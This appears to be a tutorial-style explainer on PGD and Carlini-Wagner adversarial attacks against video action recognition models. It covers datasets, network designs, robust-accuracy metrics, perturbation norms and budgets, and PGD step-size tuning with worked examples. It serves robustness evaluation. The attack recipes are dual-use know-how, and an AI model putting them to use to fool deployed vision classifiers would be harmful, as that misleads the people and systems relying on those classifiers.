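# PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on video action recognition models: how they work and how they are used to measure robustness

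## Video classifiers, adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

Video action recognition is the task of naming what someone is doing in a short video, such as archery, brushing teeth or shaking hands. The best models for this task are neural networks. As with neural networks for still images, someone who knows the model can make it give the wrong answer by changing pixel values by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure for finding one is called an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and Carlini-Wagner (CW) are two such attacks. Researchers use them mostly to measure robustness, by attacking a model on a set of test videos and reporting how often it still names the right action.

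PGD can drastically reduce a video classifier's accuracy. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) tested a network that named the action correctly in 92.3% of its test videos. Under PGD, its accuracy fell to around 2%, compared with 1% for random guessing among the 101 possible actions.

### From video to label

A video classifier takes a clip as input rather than a whole video at once. The clip has a fixed number of frames, often 16 or 32, and is stored as an array of frames × height × width × colour channels. A clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels with three colour channels contains 602,112 numbers, and an attacker can change all of them. The classifier outputs a single label from a fixed list.

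*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs the same tests on 30 video classifiers, describes the steps from video file to label: decode the video, sample one or more clips from it, resize, crop and normalise the frames, run the network on each clip, and combine the results into one label for the video.

Three datasets recur in this work.

| Dataset | Year | Classes | Videos | Source |
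|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB-51 | 2011 | 51 | 6,766 | films and web video |
| UCF-101 | 2012 | 101 | 13,320 | YouTube |
| Kinetics-400 | 2017 | 400 | 306,245 | YouTube |

The dataset papers also call each of these short videos a "clip", though one can run to hundreds of frames, so the word's meaning depends on context. The average video in UCF-101 lasts 7.2 seconds at 25 frames per second, according to Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*. The dataset is less varied than its size suggests, because its 13,320 short videos come from only about 2,500 original videos. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) point this out in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, and note that seven of the short videos show the same person brushing their hair. To avoid this repetition, Kinetics-400 takes only one ten-second stretch from each YouTube video.

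Kinetics has a different problem because its YouTube videos disappear over time. Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, found that 18,059 of the 20,000 validation videos were still available in October 2020. Two groups reporting results on "the Kinetics-400 validation set" may therefore have tested on different videos. HMDB-51 also has a small discrepancy, as Serre Lab's official *HMDB51* page now lists 6,849 videos. Both older sets are still used, for instance in *Two-Stream temporal transformer for video action classification* (2026).

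### How the networks combine frames

A convolutional network for images slides small filters across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position. An ordinary 2D filter applied to a stack of frames outputs a single image, so the order of events is lost after one layer. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, avoided this loss with C3D, whose filters cover 3 × 3 pixels and three frames and slide along time as well as space. Each layer then outputs another small video. C3D takes 16-frame clips as input, and Tran and colleagues averaged its predictions on ten clips to label a video. On a large sports dataset, one version scored 46.1% on single clips and 61.1% on whole videos, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is for clips or videos.

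*Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (Carreira and Zisserman, 2017) introduced I3D, which "inflates" a network already trained on photographs. It repeats each 2D filter N times along the time axis and divides the weights by N, which guarantees that a frozen video gets the same response as the single photograph. Training on 64-frame clips then adapts the filters to motion. The full version adds a second network that takes optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves between frames, and averages the two networks' predictions. This raised accuracy on UCF-101 from 84.5% to 93.4%. The second network complicates attacks because a separate algorithm computes the flow, so gradients taken through the network alone stop at the flow field instead of reaching the pixels.

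SlowFast networks run two convolutional pathways at different frame rates. In the standard example in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018), the input is 64 consecutive frames. The Slow pathway takes every sixteenth frame, four in all, and uses most of the network's capacity to represent what is in the scene. The Fast pathway takes every second frame, 32 in all, to capture motion. It has an eighth as many channels and accounts for about a fifth of the total computation. Connections at several depths feed the Fast features into the Slow pathway, and the final classifier uses the pooled features of both. Half of the 64 frames enter neither pathway, so perturbing them does not affect the prediction.

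Video transformers replace convolution with attention. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which cuts each frame into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector. An attention layer then updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, where the weights depend on how well their contents match. For eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels, comparing every patch with every other takes 1,569 comparisons per patch. TimeSformer reduces this to 206 by comparing each patch first with the same position in the other frames and then with the rest of its own frame. It reached 78.0% accuracy on Kinetics-400. Large pretrained encoders have since reached roughly 83–89%, according to the comparison in *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

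How much these models rely on motion depends heavily on the training data. When Bertasius and colleagues removed all attention across time, accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell only from 78.0% to 76.9%, but on Something-Something V2, where the movement defines the class, it fell from 59.5% to 36.6%. *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two otherwise identical models on the same cooking video. The one trained on Kinetics-600 attended to the ginger, garlic and coriander, while the one trained on Something-Something V2 followed the knife. HMDB-51 leans towards motion by comparison. For ten of its actions, *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011) reports 35% accuracy from joint positions in single frames and 54% from motion features. A robustness figure from Kinetics-400 therefore probably reflects in large part how robustly a model recognises objects and scenery.

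### Logits, margins and gradients

The last layer of a classifier gives every class a raw score, its logit, and the predicted label is the class with the highest one. Write z_j for the logit of class j and y for the true class. The margin is

margin = z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j

and the classifier is wrong when it falls below zero. Training uses a different quantity. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, which is small when the model gives the true class a high probability.

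A toy classifier with three actions gives a clip of archery logits of 6 for archery, 4 for golf and 1 for bowling. The margin is 2, the probability of archery is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If a perturbation changes the logits to 4.5, 5 and 1, the margin falls to −0.5, the loss rises to 0.99 and the label becomes golf. A loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct label because the true class has more than half the probability, but above that level the loss can rise without the label changing. Margin-based losses, including the one in the CW attack, track the label more directly.

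To raise the loss, an attacker uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each value in the clip. The gradient has the same shape as the clip, and each entry gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker adjusts the pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights and lower the loss.

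For a small perturbation δ, the change in loss is approximately the sum of each gradient entry times the corresponding entry of δ. Because this sum has so many terms, invisible changes to each pixel value can add up to a large change in loss. Suppose the gradient entries for the 602,112-value clip have an average magnitude of 0.0001, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Moving every value by 8/255 in its harmful direction raises the loss by about 1.9 on this estimate, more than enough to overturn the archery label.

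### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A robustness figure is meaningless without a description of the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to robustness testing, recommends specifying the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, such as golf, which is harder, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

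Capability usually means a limit on the size of δ, called the budget and written ε. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting all 602,112 values by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 24, whereas changing one value from 0 to 1 makes both norms 1. PGD searches within a fixed budget, while the CW attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

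A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker cannot, and must either query the model repeatedly or build the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers. If the classifier is protected by a defence, such as a purifier that processes each clip to remove perturbations, a grey-box attack uses the classifier's gradients and ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed against both. Plinskiy and colleagues call the grey-box case "non-adaptive" and apply the defence only when they score the finished perturbation. They warn that such attacks can make a defended model look more robust than it is.

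### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered clips that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test clips that it still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of clips classified correctly before the attack that the attack causes the model to misclassify.

Say a test has 100 clips and the model gets 90 right. An attack flips 72 of those. Eighteen correct clips remain, so robust accuracy is 18%, but the success rate is 72 out of 90, or 80%. The figures do not add up to 100% because they have different denominators. Provided that clips the model already got wrong stay wrong, one follows from the other:

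robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Results from Plinskiy and colleagues show why a reader needs more than one of these numbers. UniFormerV2, a transformer, had a clean accuracy of 86.7% and an attack success rate of 68.9%. TSM, an older network that shifts features between frames, had a clean accuracy of 63.1% and an attack success rate of 54.9%. TSM looks much more robust by success rate, but the two models have nearly the same robust accuracy, 28.5% for TSM and 27.0% for UniFormerV2, because TSM classified fewer videos correctly before the attacks.

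### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of clips that the model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget, as defined in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019). There are too many perturbations to check them all. Even if each value in the 16-frame clip could only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, there would be 3 to the power 602,112 combinations, a number with more than 287,000 digits. Verification is computationally intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, so testers use attacks, which search a tiny part of this space.

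One successful perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that clip, and anyone can verify this by running the model once on the perturbed clip. If the search fails, the model may still be vulnerable, since a better attack might have succeeded. In the example above, the model is vulnerable on the 72 flipped clips and may also be vulnerable on the other 18, so its true robust accuracy is at most 18%.

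A second attack can lower this bound but never raise it, provided that the tester combines the results clip by clip. If the second attack flips only 60 clips, but four of them are among the 18 that survived the first, the bound drops to 14%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, counts a point as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. An average over attacks instead mixes the results of strong and weak attacks. In *VCR-Bench*, robust accuracy pooled over undefended models ran from 3.8% under the most effective attack to 67.0% under the least effective. The attacks do not all change the video in the same way, so these figures are not bounds on exactly the same quantity. Even so, the 27.0% for UniFormerV2 is an average over attacks, not a worst case.

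An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound can be far too high even when the tester runs the attack extensively. On a classifier of handwritten digits, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* reports a bound more than 22 percentage points below the one from an extensive PGD run. Poor settings can raise the bound further. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists a badly chosen step size and too few iterations as ways to make a model appear more robust than it is. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the label, but this bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models trained without certification.

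## Choosing the norm, the perturbation size and the clip to attack

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide how to measure the perturbation, how large it may be, which frames it may change, and whether to add it before or after resizing the frames for the network. Any of these decisions can change the robust accuracy measured for the same model.

### How the two norms scale with clip size

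A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a clip of 32 such frames has 4,816,896. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, each value can change by up to 8/255 in both, but the L2 norm of such a change grows with the number of values. Changing each of d values by ε gives an L2 norm of ε√d, which for ε = 8/255 is 12.2 on the image and 68.9 on the clip.

A fixed L2 budget, spread evenly, allows a smaller change to each value as the clip gets longer. A budget of 2 spread evenly over the 32-frame clip changes each value by only about 0.23/255, less than a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit video. The attacker could instead use the same budget to change every value in a single frame by 1.3/255, or to switch four values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest of the clip unchanged.

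*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) compares tests across norms by converting an L∞ budget ε into an L2 budget of ε√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The paper trained small image networks against L∞ and L2 attacks, and the two sets of results nearly coincided after this conversion. The L2 attacker still has more freedom, because the converted budget allows every perturbation within the L∞ budget, plus others that concentrate the change in a few places.

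### Budgets in published tests

Most video work uses the L∞ norm, and *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (2021) describes untargeted L∞ attacks as the common choice. Perturbation budgets vary considerably. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their models at 8/255 and tested them only at larger budgets. In *VideoPure*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a smaller L∞ budget and also an L2 budget. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) allowed 10/255 and called the result "quasi-imperceptible".

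| Work | Test data | L∞ budget, in 255ths | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* | UCF-101, Jester (hand gestures) | 10 | none |
| Kinfu and Vidal | UCF-101 | 4, 8, 12 | none |
| Wang and colleagues | UCF-101, HMDB-51 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | none |
| Jiang and colleagues | UCF-101, Kinetics-400 | 4 | 2 |
| Plinskiy and colleagues | Kinetics-400 | 8 | none |

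On the clips in *VideoPure*, which have 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels, the L∞ budget of 4/255 permits an L2 norm of up to 34.4, about 17 times the paper's L2 budget. Doing better in the L2 test than in the L∞ test therefore doesn't show that a model resists L2 attacks better, because the perturbations in the L2 test are much smaller.

Viewers would probably also notice some of the perturbations in the table. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3/255, as invisible. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, show a photograph in which an L∞ perturbation visibly distorts the smooth sky. Testing at several budgets, as Kinfu and Vidal did, makes the results less dependent on one debatable threshold.

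### A linear model that averages frames

A simple model shows what the number of frames does to these distances. Suppose a classifier has two classes, computes a linear margin w · x_t + b for each frame x_t, and averages over the T frames of the clip:

m = (1/T) Σ_t (w · x_t + b)

A perturbation δ changes this margin by (1/T) Σ_t w · δ_t, so each pixel value in the clip has a weight of w_i/T. Adding frames gives the attacker more values to change but reduces the weight of each.

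Under an L∞ budget ε, the best attack moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is their L1 norm. Each frame contributes ‖w‖₁/T to that sum and there are T frames, so T cancels. The perturbation that just brings the margin to zero has size

L∞ distance = m / ‖w‖₁

Under an L2 budget, the best attack is proportional to the weights, and it lowers the margin by ε times their L2 norm. Over the whole clip that norm is √(T · ‖w‖₂²/T²) = ‖w‖₂/√T, which gives

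L2 distance = m√T / ‖w‖₂

If each frame has 150,528 weights of magnitude 0.001 and the margin is 1, the L∞ distance is 1/150.5, or about 1.7/255, for any number of frames. The L2 distance grows from 2.6 for one frame to 14.6 for 32, although the attack moves every value by 1.7/255 in both cases. An attacker who may change only one of the 32 frames has to move that frame's values 32 times as far, by 54/255.

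With more than two classes there is one such distance for each wrong class, and the smallest is the one that matters.

### Does a longer clip make the model easier to fool?

In the frame-averaging model, adding frames does not make the attack easier. The L∞ distance needed to flip the prediction stays the same, and with a fixed L2 budget the attack becomes harder. An L2 budget of 5 is enough to flip the single frame but far too small for the 32-frame clip. The model is therefore a counterexample to the common view, stated by Jiang and colleagues, that video models are more susceptible than image models because videos have more dimensions and so give attackers a larger surface.

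The result depends on how quickly each value's influence shrinks as the clip grows. In the table, the margin stays at 1 and only that rate changes.

| Influence of each value | L∞ distance, 1 frame → 32 frames | L2 distance, 1 frame → 32 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks as 1/T (frame averaging) | 1.7/255 → 1.7/255 | 2.6 → 14.6 |
| Shrinks as 1/√T | 1.7/255 → 0.30/255 | 2.6 → 2.6 |
| Does not shrink | 1.7/255 → 0.05/255 | 2.6 → 0.46 |

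Untrained networks behave like the middle row. Their initial weights are usually random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the gradient on each input value then shrinks only as 1/√d, so the damage from a given change per value grows as √d. The proof covers ordinary convolutional networks at the start of training, but not the residual connections that many video models use.

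To see whether training changes this, they enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. After ordinary training, vulnerability still grew with √d, although clean accuracy was the same at every size. Adversarial training with PGD removed the dependence once it was strong enough, at about the strength where it began to reduce accuracy.

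Shafahi and colleagues did something similar with handwritten digits, and their result favours the averaging model. They proved that if some L2 budget is enough to fool every possible classifier of the original digits, then doubling the side of the image exactly doubles that budget, so enlargement alone adds no unavoidable weakness. Their adversarially trained networks followed the predicted doubling, but their ordinarily trained ones became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so the extra vulnerability came from the training.

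Unlike copied pixels, though, real extra frames contain new information. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution photographs to between 64 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. They then measured the mean squared error, the average squared change per value, that PGD needed to fool a network on 90% of images. For the most robust network at each size, this error fell as image size increased, by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for a task of identifying which AI generator made an image.

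The largest images had 39 times as many values as the smallest. The averaging model predicts no fall in the error and the middle row of the table predicts a 39-fold fall, so the result for these networks lies between the two predictions. The choice of norm reverses the conclusion. The larger food photographs needed a smaller change per pixel, but the L2 size of the perturbation they needed was more than 2.5 times as large. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as image size increased, but that it was also lower for very small images, except under the CW attack.

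These experiments all varied image size, and it is uncertain how well their results apply to clip length. Many video networks average their features over time before the final classification, which should bring them closer to the case in the top row, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average pooling dampens input gradients. But some networks also pass information from frame to frame, which the linear model leaves out. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (2018) reports that perturbing early frames changed the predicted labels of later ones, which needed little or no perturbation.

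A tester can roughly estimate the L∞ distance from a clip to a particular model's decision boundary by dividing the margin by the L1 norm of the margin's gradient. The estimate treats the network as linear near the clip. If the model accepts clips of several lengths, the tester can repeat the calculation for each length to see which row of the table the model resembles.

### Which videos, and which frames

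The choice of videos affects both the measured robust accuracy and its precision. Jiang and colleagues took one video per class, 101 from UCF-101 and 100 from Kinetics-400, and kept only videos that all their models classified correctly. *FMVP* (2026), which also tests purification, attacks only videos that the model first classified correctly. This selection makes clean accuracy 100% before any defence is applied. If a model has 80% clean accuracy on the full test set, 60% robust accuracy on the selected videos corresponds to about 48% of all videos, and probably less, because videos that every model gets right tend to have large margins. With 100 videos, a robust accuracy of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ten percentage points.

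The next choice is where in the video the clip starts. An average UCF-101 video has about 180 frames, so a clip of 16 consecutive frames can start at about 165 of them. A perturbation computed for one starting frame works less well on a clip that starts at another. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* shows this on C3D with an iterative gradient attack close to PGD. When the same frame was attacked at each of its 16 possible positions in the clip, the perturbations for any two positions had an average correlation of only 0.17 to 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The attack's success rate fell as the classified clip shifted away from the attacked one, then rose again as the shift approached a full clip length.

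If the test code draws a new random clip each time it runs the model, it may compute the perturbation on one set of frames and score it on another. The attack then fails for a reason unrelated to the network. Plinskiy and colleagues avoid this by sampling clips deterministically. If the real attacker would not know where the clip starts, the tester can average gradients over many starts, so that the perturbation has to work for all of them.

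### One clip or a vote over several

When a system combines predictions from several clips, as C3D does, changing the prediction for one clip may not change the video's label. The size of the perturbation the attacker needs depends on how the predictions are combined. Suppose three separate clips have margins of 0.5, 0.5 and 5 for archery over golf. With a majority vote, the attacker only has to flip the two clips with margins of 0.5, which takes an L∞ perturbation of just over 0.85/255 in the linear model above. If the system instead averages the logits of the same clips, the video's margin is 2 and the attacker needs 3.4/255, four times as much.

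Averaged logits are easy to attack because the tester can differentiate the average directly. A majority vote has no useful gradient because small changes to a clip usually leave the vote count unchanged. The attack therefore has to lower the margins of individual clips until enough of their predictions change. If clips overlap, attacking each one separately would produce conflicting perturbations for the frames they share, so the tester has to optimise one perturbation for the whole video.

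### Before or after resizing and normalisation

Normalisation subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, often around 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation budget applies to the pixels before this step, but is easy to apply after it by mistake. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a change of 8/255 to the normalised values changes the pixels by only 1.6/255. The prediction of the linear model above flips at 1.7/255, so this mistake would make the model look robust at 8/255 when it is not even robust at 2/255. Treating normalisation as the first layer of the network prevents the mistake, because the attack then works on unnormalised pixel values.

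An attack can change the frames before or after resizing, and neither choice is clearly better. Attacking the resized frames is simpler and gives the attacker direct control over the network's input. Attacking the original frames is closer to what someone who uploads a video can do. Bilinear resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, so an L∞ change of at most ε before resizing is still at most ε afterwards. Every such attack on the original frames therefore has an equivalent within the same budget after resizing, and true robust accuracy is the same or lower when measured after resizing. L2 budgets need converting before the two can be compared. A 320 × 240 UCF-101 frame has about six times as many values as a 112 × 112 input, so the same change per value has an L2 norm about 2.5 times as large.

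An unexpected crop or resize can also weaken a finished perturbation. In VCR-Bench, adding a crop-and-resize step raised robust accuracy from 9.2% to 56.0% under one attack, but only from 5.2% to 9.2% under an iterative gradient attack similar to PGD.

### Rounding and compression

Attacks compute with fractional pixel values, but an ordinary video file stores 256 levels per colour channel. Rounding moves each value by at most half a level, which matters little when the attack can change values by up to 8 levels. But rounding can erase a small L2 perturbation. If an attack spreads an L2 budget of 2 evenly over the 32-frame clip, every change is about 0.23 of a level and rounds back to the original value. The perturbation has to be concentrated on fewer values to survive rounding, and the same budget allows one-level changes to 260,100 of them, or 5.4% of the clip. Scoring the clip again after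 rounding shows whether the attack still works.

Compression discards more, but larger perturbations can survive it. Jiang and colleagues ran PGD at 4/255 without accounting for compression, then compressed the attacked frames as JPEGs. Across two models and two datasets, the compression changed robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. Much smaller perturbations are less likely to survive. In one of the generator-identification tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, an average change of about 0.06/255 was enough to fool an undefended network on 90% of the images. With a network trained on JPEG-compressed images and a JPEG step before classification, the attack needed about 0.45/255.

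JPEG compresses each frame separately, whereas video formats such as H.264 also predict frames from their neighbours and store only coarse corrections. This compression may remove perturbations that change quickly from frame to frame, even where JPEG would keep them. A test meant to represent uploaded videos should encode the attacked video at a realistic quality, decode it, and score the decoded frames.

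## Running PGD on a video classifier

Once the tester has fixed the norm, the budget and the clip, PGD takes only a few lines of code. It searches within the budget for the perturbation that raises the loss most. To do this, it takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it leaves the budget. The settings are harder to get right, and on video a poor step size alone can make PGD a weak attack.

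### The algorithm

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the version that most testers now use. Its inputs are a clip x with pixel values from 0 to 1, the true label y, a budget ε, a step size α, a number of iterations and a number of restarts. For an L∞ budget it runs like this:

1. Draw a random perturbation δ, with each entry anywhere between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1.
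2. Run the classifier on x + δ and compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to every pixel value in every frame.
3. Add α to each entry of δ where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Project δ back into the budget by setting entries above ε to ε and entries below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip x + δ to the range 0 to 1 again, so that every pixel stays valid.
6. Check the label, and save δ if the model now gets the clip wrong or if the loss is the highest so far.
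7. Repeat from step 2 until the iterations run out, then restart from a new random perturbation.

Steps 2 to 5 fit on one line, where Π stands for the projection and clipping:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)))

The random start does almost no damage by itself. In the earlier archery example, harmful changes of 8/255 raised the loss by about 1.9, while random changes of up to 8/255 mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.0014. The random start helps when the gradient at the clean clip is misleading, because the search begins from a different point.

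A single backward pass gives the gradient for all frames at once. Frames that the model doesn't use, such as half of the 64 in the SlowFast example, have a gradient of zero, so they keep their random noise. All other values move by the same amount, however small their gradients. Under an L∞ budget, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker loses nothing by moving them all.

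For a targeted attack, the tester replaces y with the wanted label and subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it.

### FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD

PGD grew out of a one-step attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which starts from the clean input and moves every value by the whole budget at once:

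δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

If the loss were linear, no perturbation within the budget could raise it more than FGSM's, because each value raises the loss most when it moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient. FGSM is therefore the exact worst case for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. On a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

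Deep networks are only roughly linear, so once every value has moved by ε, the original gradient may no longer point in a direction that increases the loss. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested FGSM on a photograph classifier. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets reduced it little further until they passed 32/255. Their alternative, usually called I-FGSM or the basic iterative method, moves each value by only 1/255 at a time, recomputes the gradient after every step and clips the result to the budget. It reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48/255.

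I-FGSM differs from PGD only in starting from the clean input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the two nearly identical and warns that running both adds little to a test. Because I-FGSM has no random start, it follows the same path every time, and restarting it gives the same result.

PGD's extra iterations matter most on models that resist FGSM. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained classifier for small photographs with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

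### Four iterations by hand

Take three pixel values, one from each of three frames, at 120, 2 and 200 on the 0–255 scale. The budget is 4 and the step size is 1. Suppose that the model has two classes and that changes of a, b and c to the three values give it a margin of

margin = 0.8 − 0.2a + 0.1b + 0.1(c − 2)²

With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls. The attack therefore raises a, lowers b and moves c towards 2.

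| Iteration | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clip | 120 | 2 | 200 | 1.200 |
| Random start | 120.5 | 3 | 203.5 | 1.025 |
| 1 | 121.5 | 2 | 202.5 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 122.5 | 1 | 201.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 123.5 | 0 | 202.5 | −0.075 |
| 4 | 124 | 0 | 201.5 | −0.175 |

The label changes at iteration 3. At iteration 4, the step moves value 1 to 124.5, and projection brings it back to 124, the edge of the budget. The same step moves value 2 to −1, which is not a valid pixel value, so clipping returns it to 0. The attack is strongest when value 3 is 202, but steps of 1 only move it back and forth between 201.5 and 202.5.

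On the same clip, FGSM moves the values to 124, 0 and 204. This overshoots the best setting of value 3 and leaves a margin of 0.2, so the model still gives the correct label.

### The L2 version

Under an L2 budget, the step and the projection change. The attack divides the gradient g by its own L2 norm and moves a distance α in that direction:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a one-step attack that normalises the gradient in this way. If the norm of δ then exceeds ε, the projection multiplies all of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. The last step clips the pixels to their valid range, which can only move values back towards their originals and so never pushes the norm of δ above ε.

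With an L2 step, values with large gradients move further than the rest. From the clean clip in the example, a sign step of 1 moves all three values by 1, while an L2 step of length 1 moves them by 0.44, −0.22 and 0.87. On video, the norm has to cover the whole clip. Code written for images may normalise each frame separately, which makes the attack change every frame by the same L2 distance at each step. Computing one norm over a whole batch of clips is also wrong, because it shortens every clip's step.

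Step sizes do not carry over between the L∞ and L2 norms. If a tester keeps α = 2/255 from an L∞ run and switches to an L2 budget of 2, PGD needs 255 steps to reach the edge of the budget, and a 20-step run covers less than a tenth of that distance.

### How the step size changes the attack

Kinfu and Vidal measured how step size affects PGD on video. They attacked a 3D ResNeXt-101, a 3D convolutional network pretrained on Kinetics-700 and fine-tuned on UCF-101. They ran L∞ PGD at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 with many combinations of step size and number of iterations, and plotted the loss each combination reached.

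Only a thin range of step sizes gave a strong attack. Smaller steps produced a very weak one, larger steps also lowered the loss, and from α = 2ε upwards the loss was flat. The best step size was about 1.0/255 for the budget of 4/255 and 1.8/255 for the budget of 8/255. Across budgets from 1/255 to 12/255, the best step size followed a straight line:

α ≈ 0.2(ε + 1), with α and ε in 255ths

The formula's result depends on the units of ε. If a tester enters ε on the 0–1 scale, as 8/255 = 0.031, the formula gives 0.206, or about 53/255, which is more than six times the budget and far into the flat region.

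The best step sizes for video are close to those already used on images. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Durgule (2026) used α = 0.25ε in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a study of PGD runs on small images of clothing, and called this consistent with common practice. For a budget of 8/255, that rule gives a step of 2.0/255, while the video formula gives 1.8/255. The attack weakened quickly when the step size was above or below the formula's value, which is more surprising than the formula itself.

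### Why small and large steps fail

If the step size is too small, the perturbation doesn't get far enough. With α = 0.1/255, twenty iterations can move a pixel value by at most 2/255, so an attack reported with a budget of 8/255 has used at most a quarter of it, apart from any random noise added at the start.

Large steps fail because the gradient describes the loss only near the current point. When hundreds of thousands of values change a lot at once, the gradient at the old point is a poor predictor of the loss at the new one. The size of a fixed step also limits how close each value can get to its best setting.

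The flat region follows from the projection. The budget lets each value range over an interval of width 2ε. A step of 2ε or more therefore carries the value to the far edge or beyond it from any starting point, and the projection puts it exactly on the edge. After one step,

δ = ε · sign(gradient)

and α has dropped out of the result. A step size of 2ε gives exactly the same attack as one of 100ε. Each iteration amounts to an FGSM perturbation that uses the gradient from the previous point, and every value whose gradient changes sign jumps from one face of the budget to the other.

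In the three-value example, with a step size of 2ε = 8, the first iteration moves value 3 from 203.5 to 196 and raises the margin to 3.4. The next moves it to 204, where the margin is 0.2. The run then alternates between these two points and never changes the label, though steps of 1 changed it in three iterations.

After ten epochs of adversarial training, a wider range of PGD step sizes worked well against Kinfu and Vidal's network, including the one that had worked best before the training. A step size tuned on an adversarially trained model could therefore fall outside the narrower range that works against a model without that training.

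The formula comes from one network and one dataset, so it may not hold for others. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that the best step size differs substantially between defences. Kinfu and Vidal also chose the step size that gave the highest average loss, which need not be the one that fools the model on the most clips. Clips that the model already gets wrong can dominate the average, because their loss can keep rising without limit.

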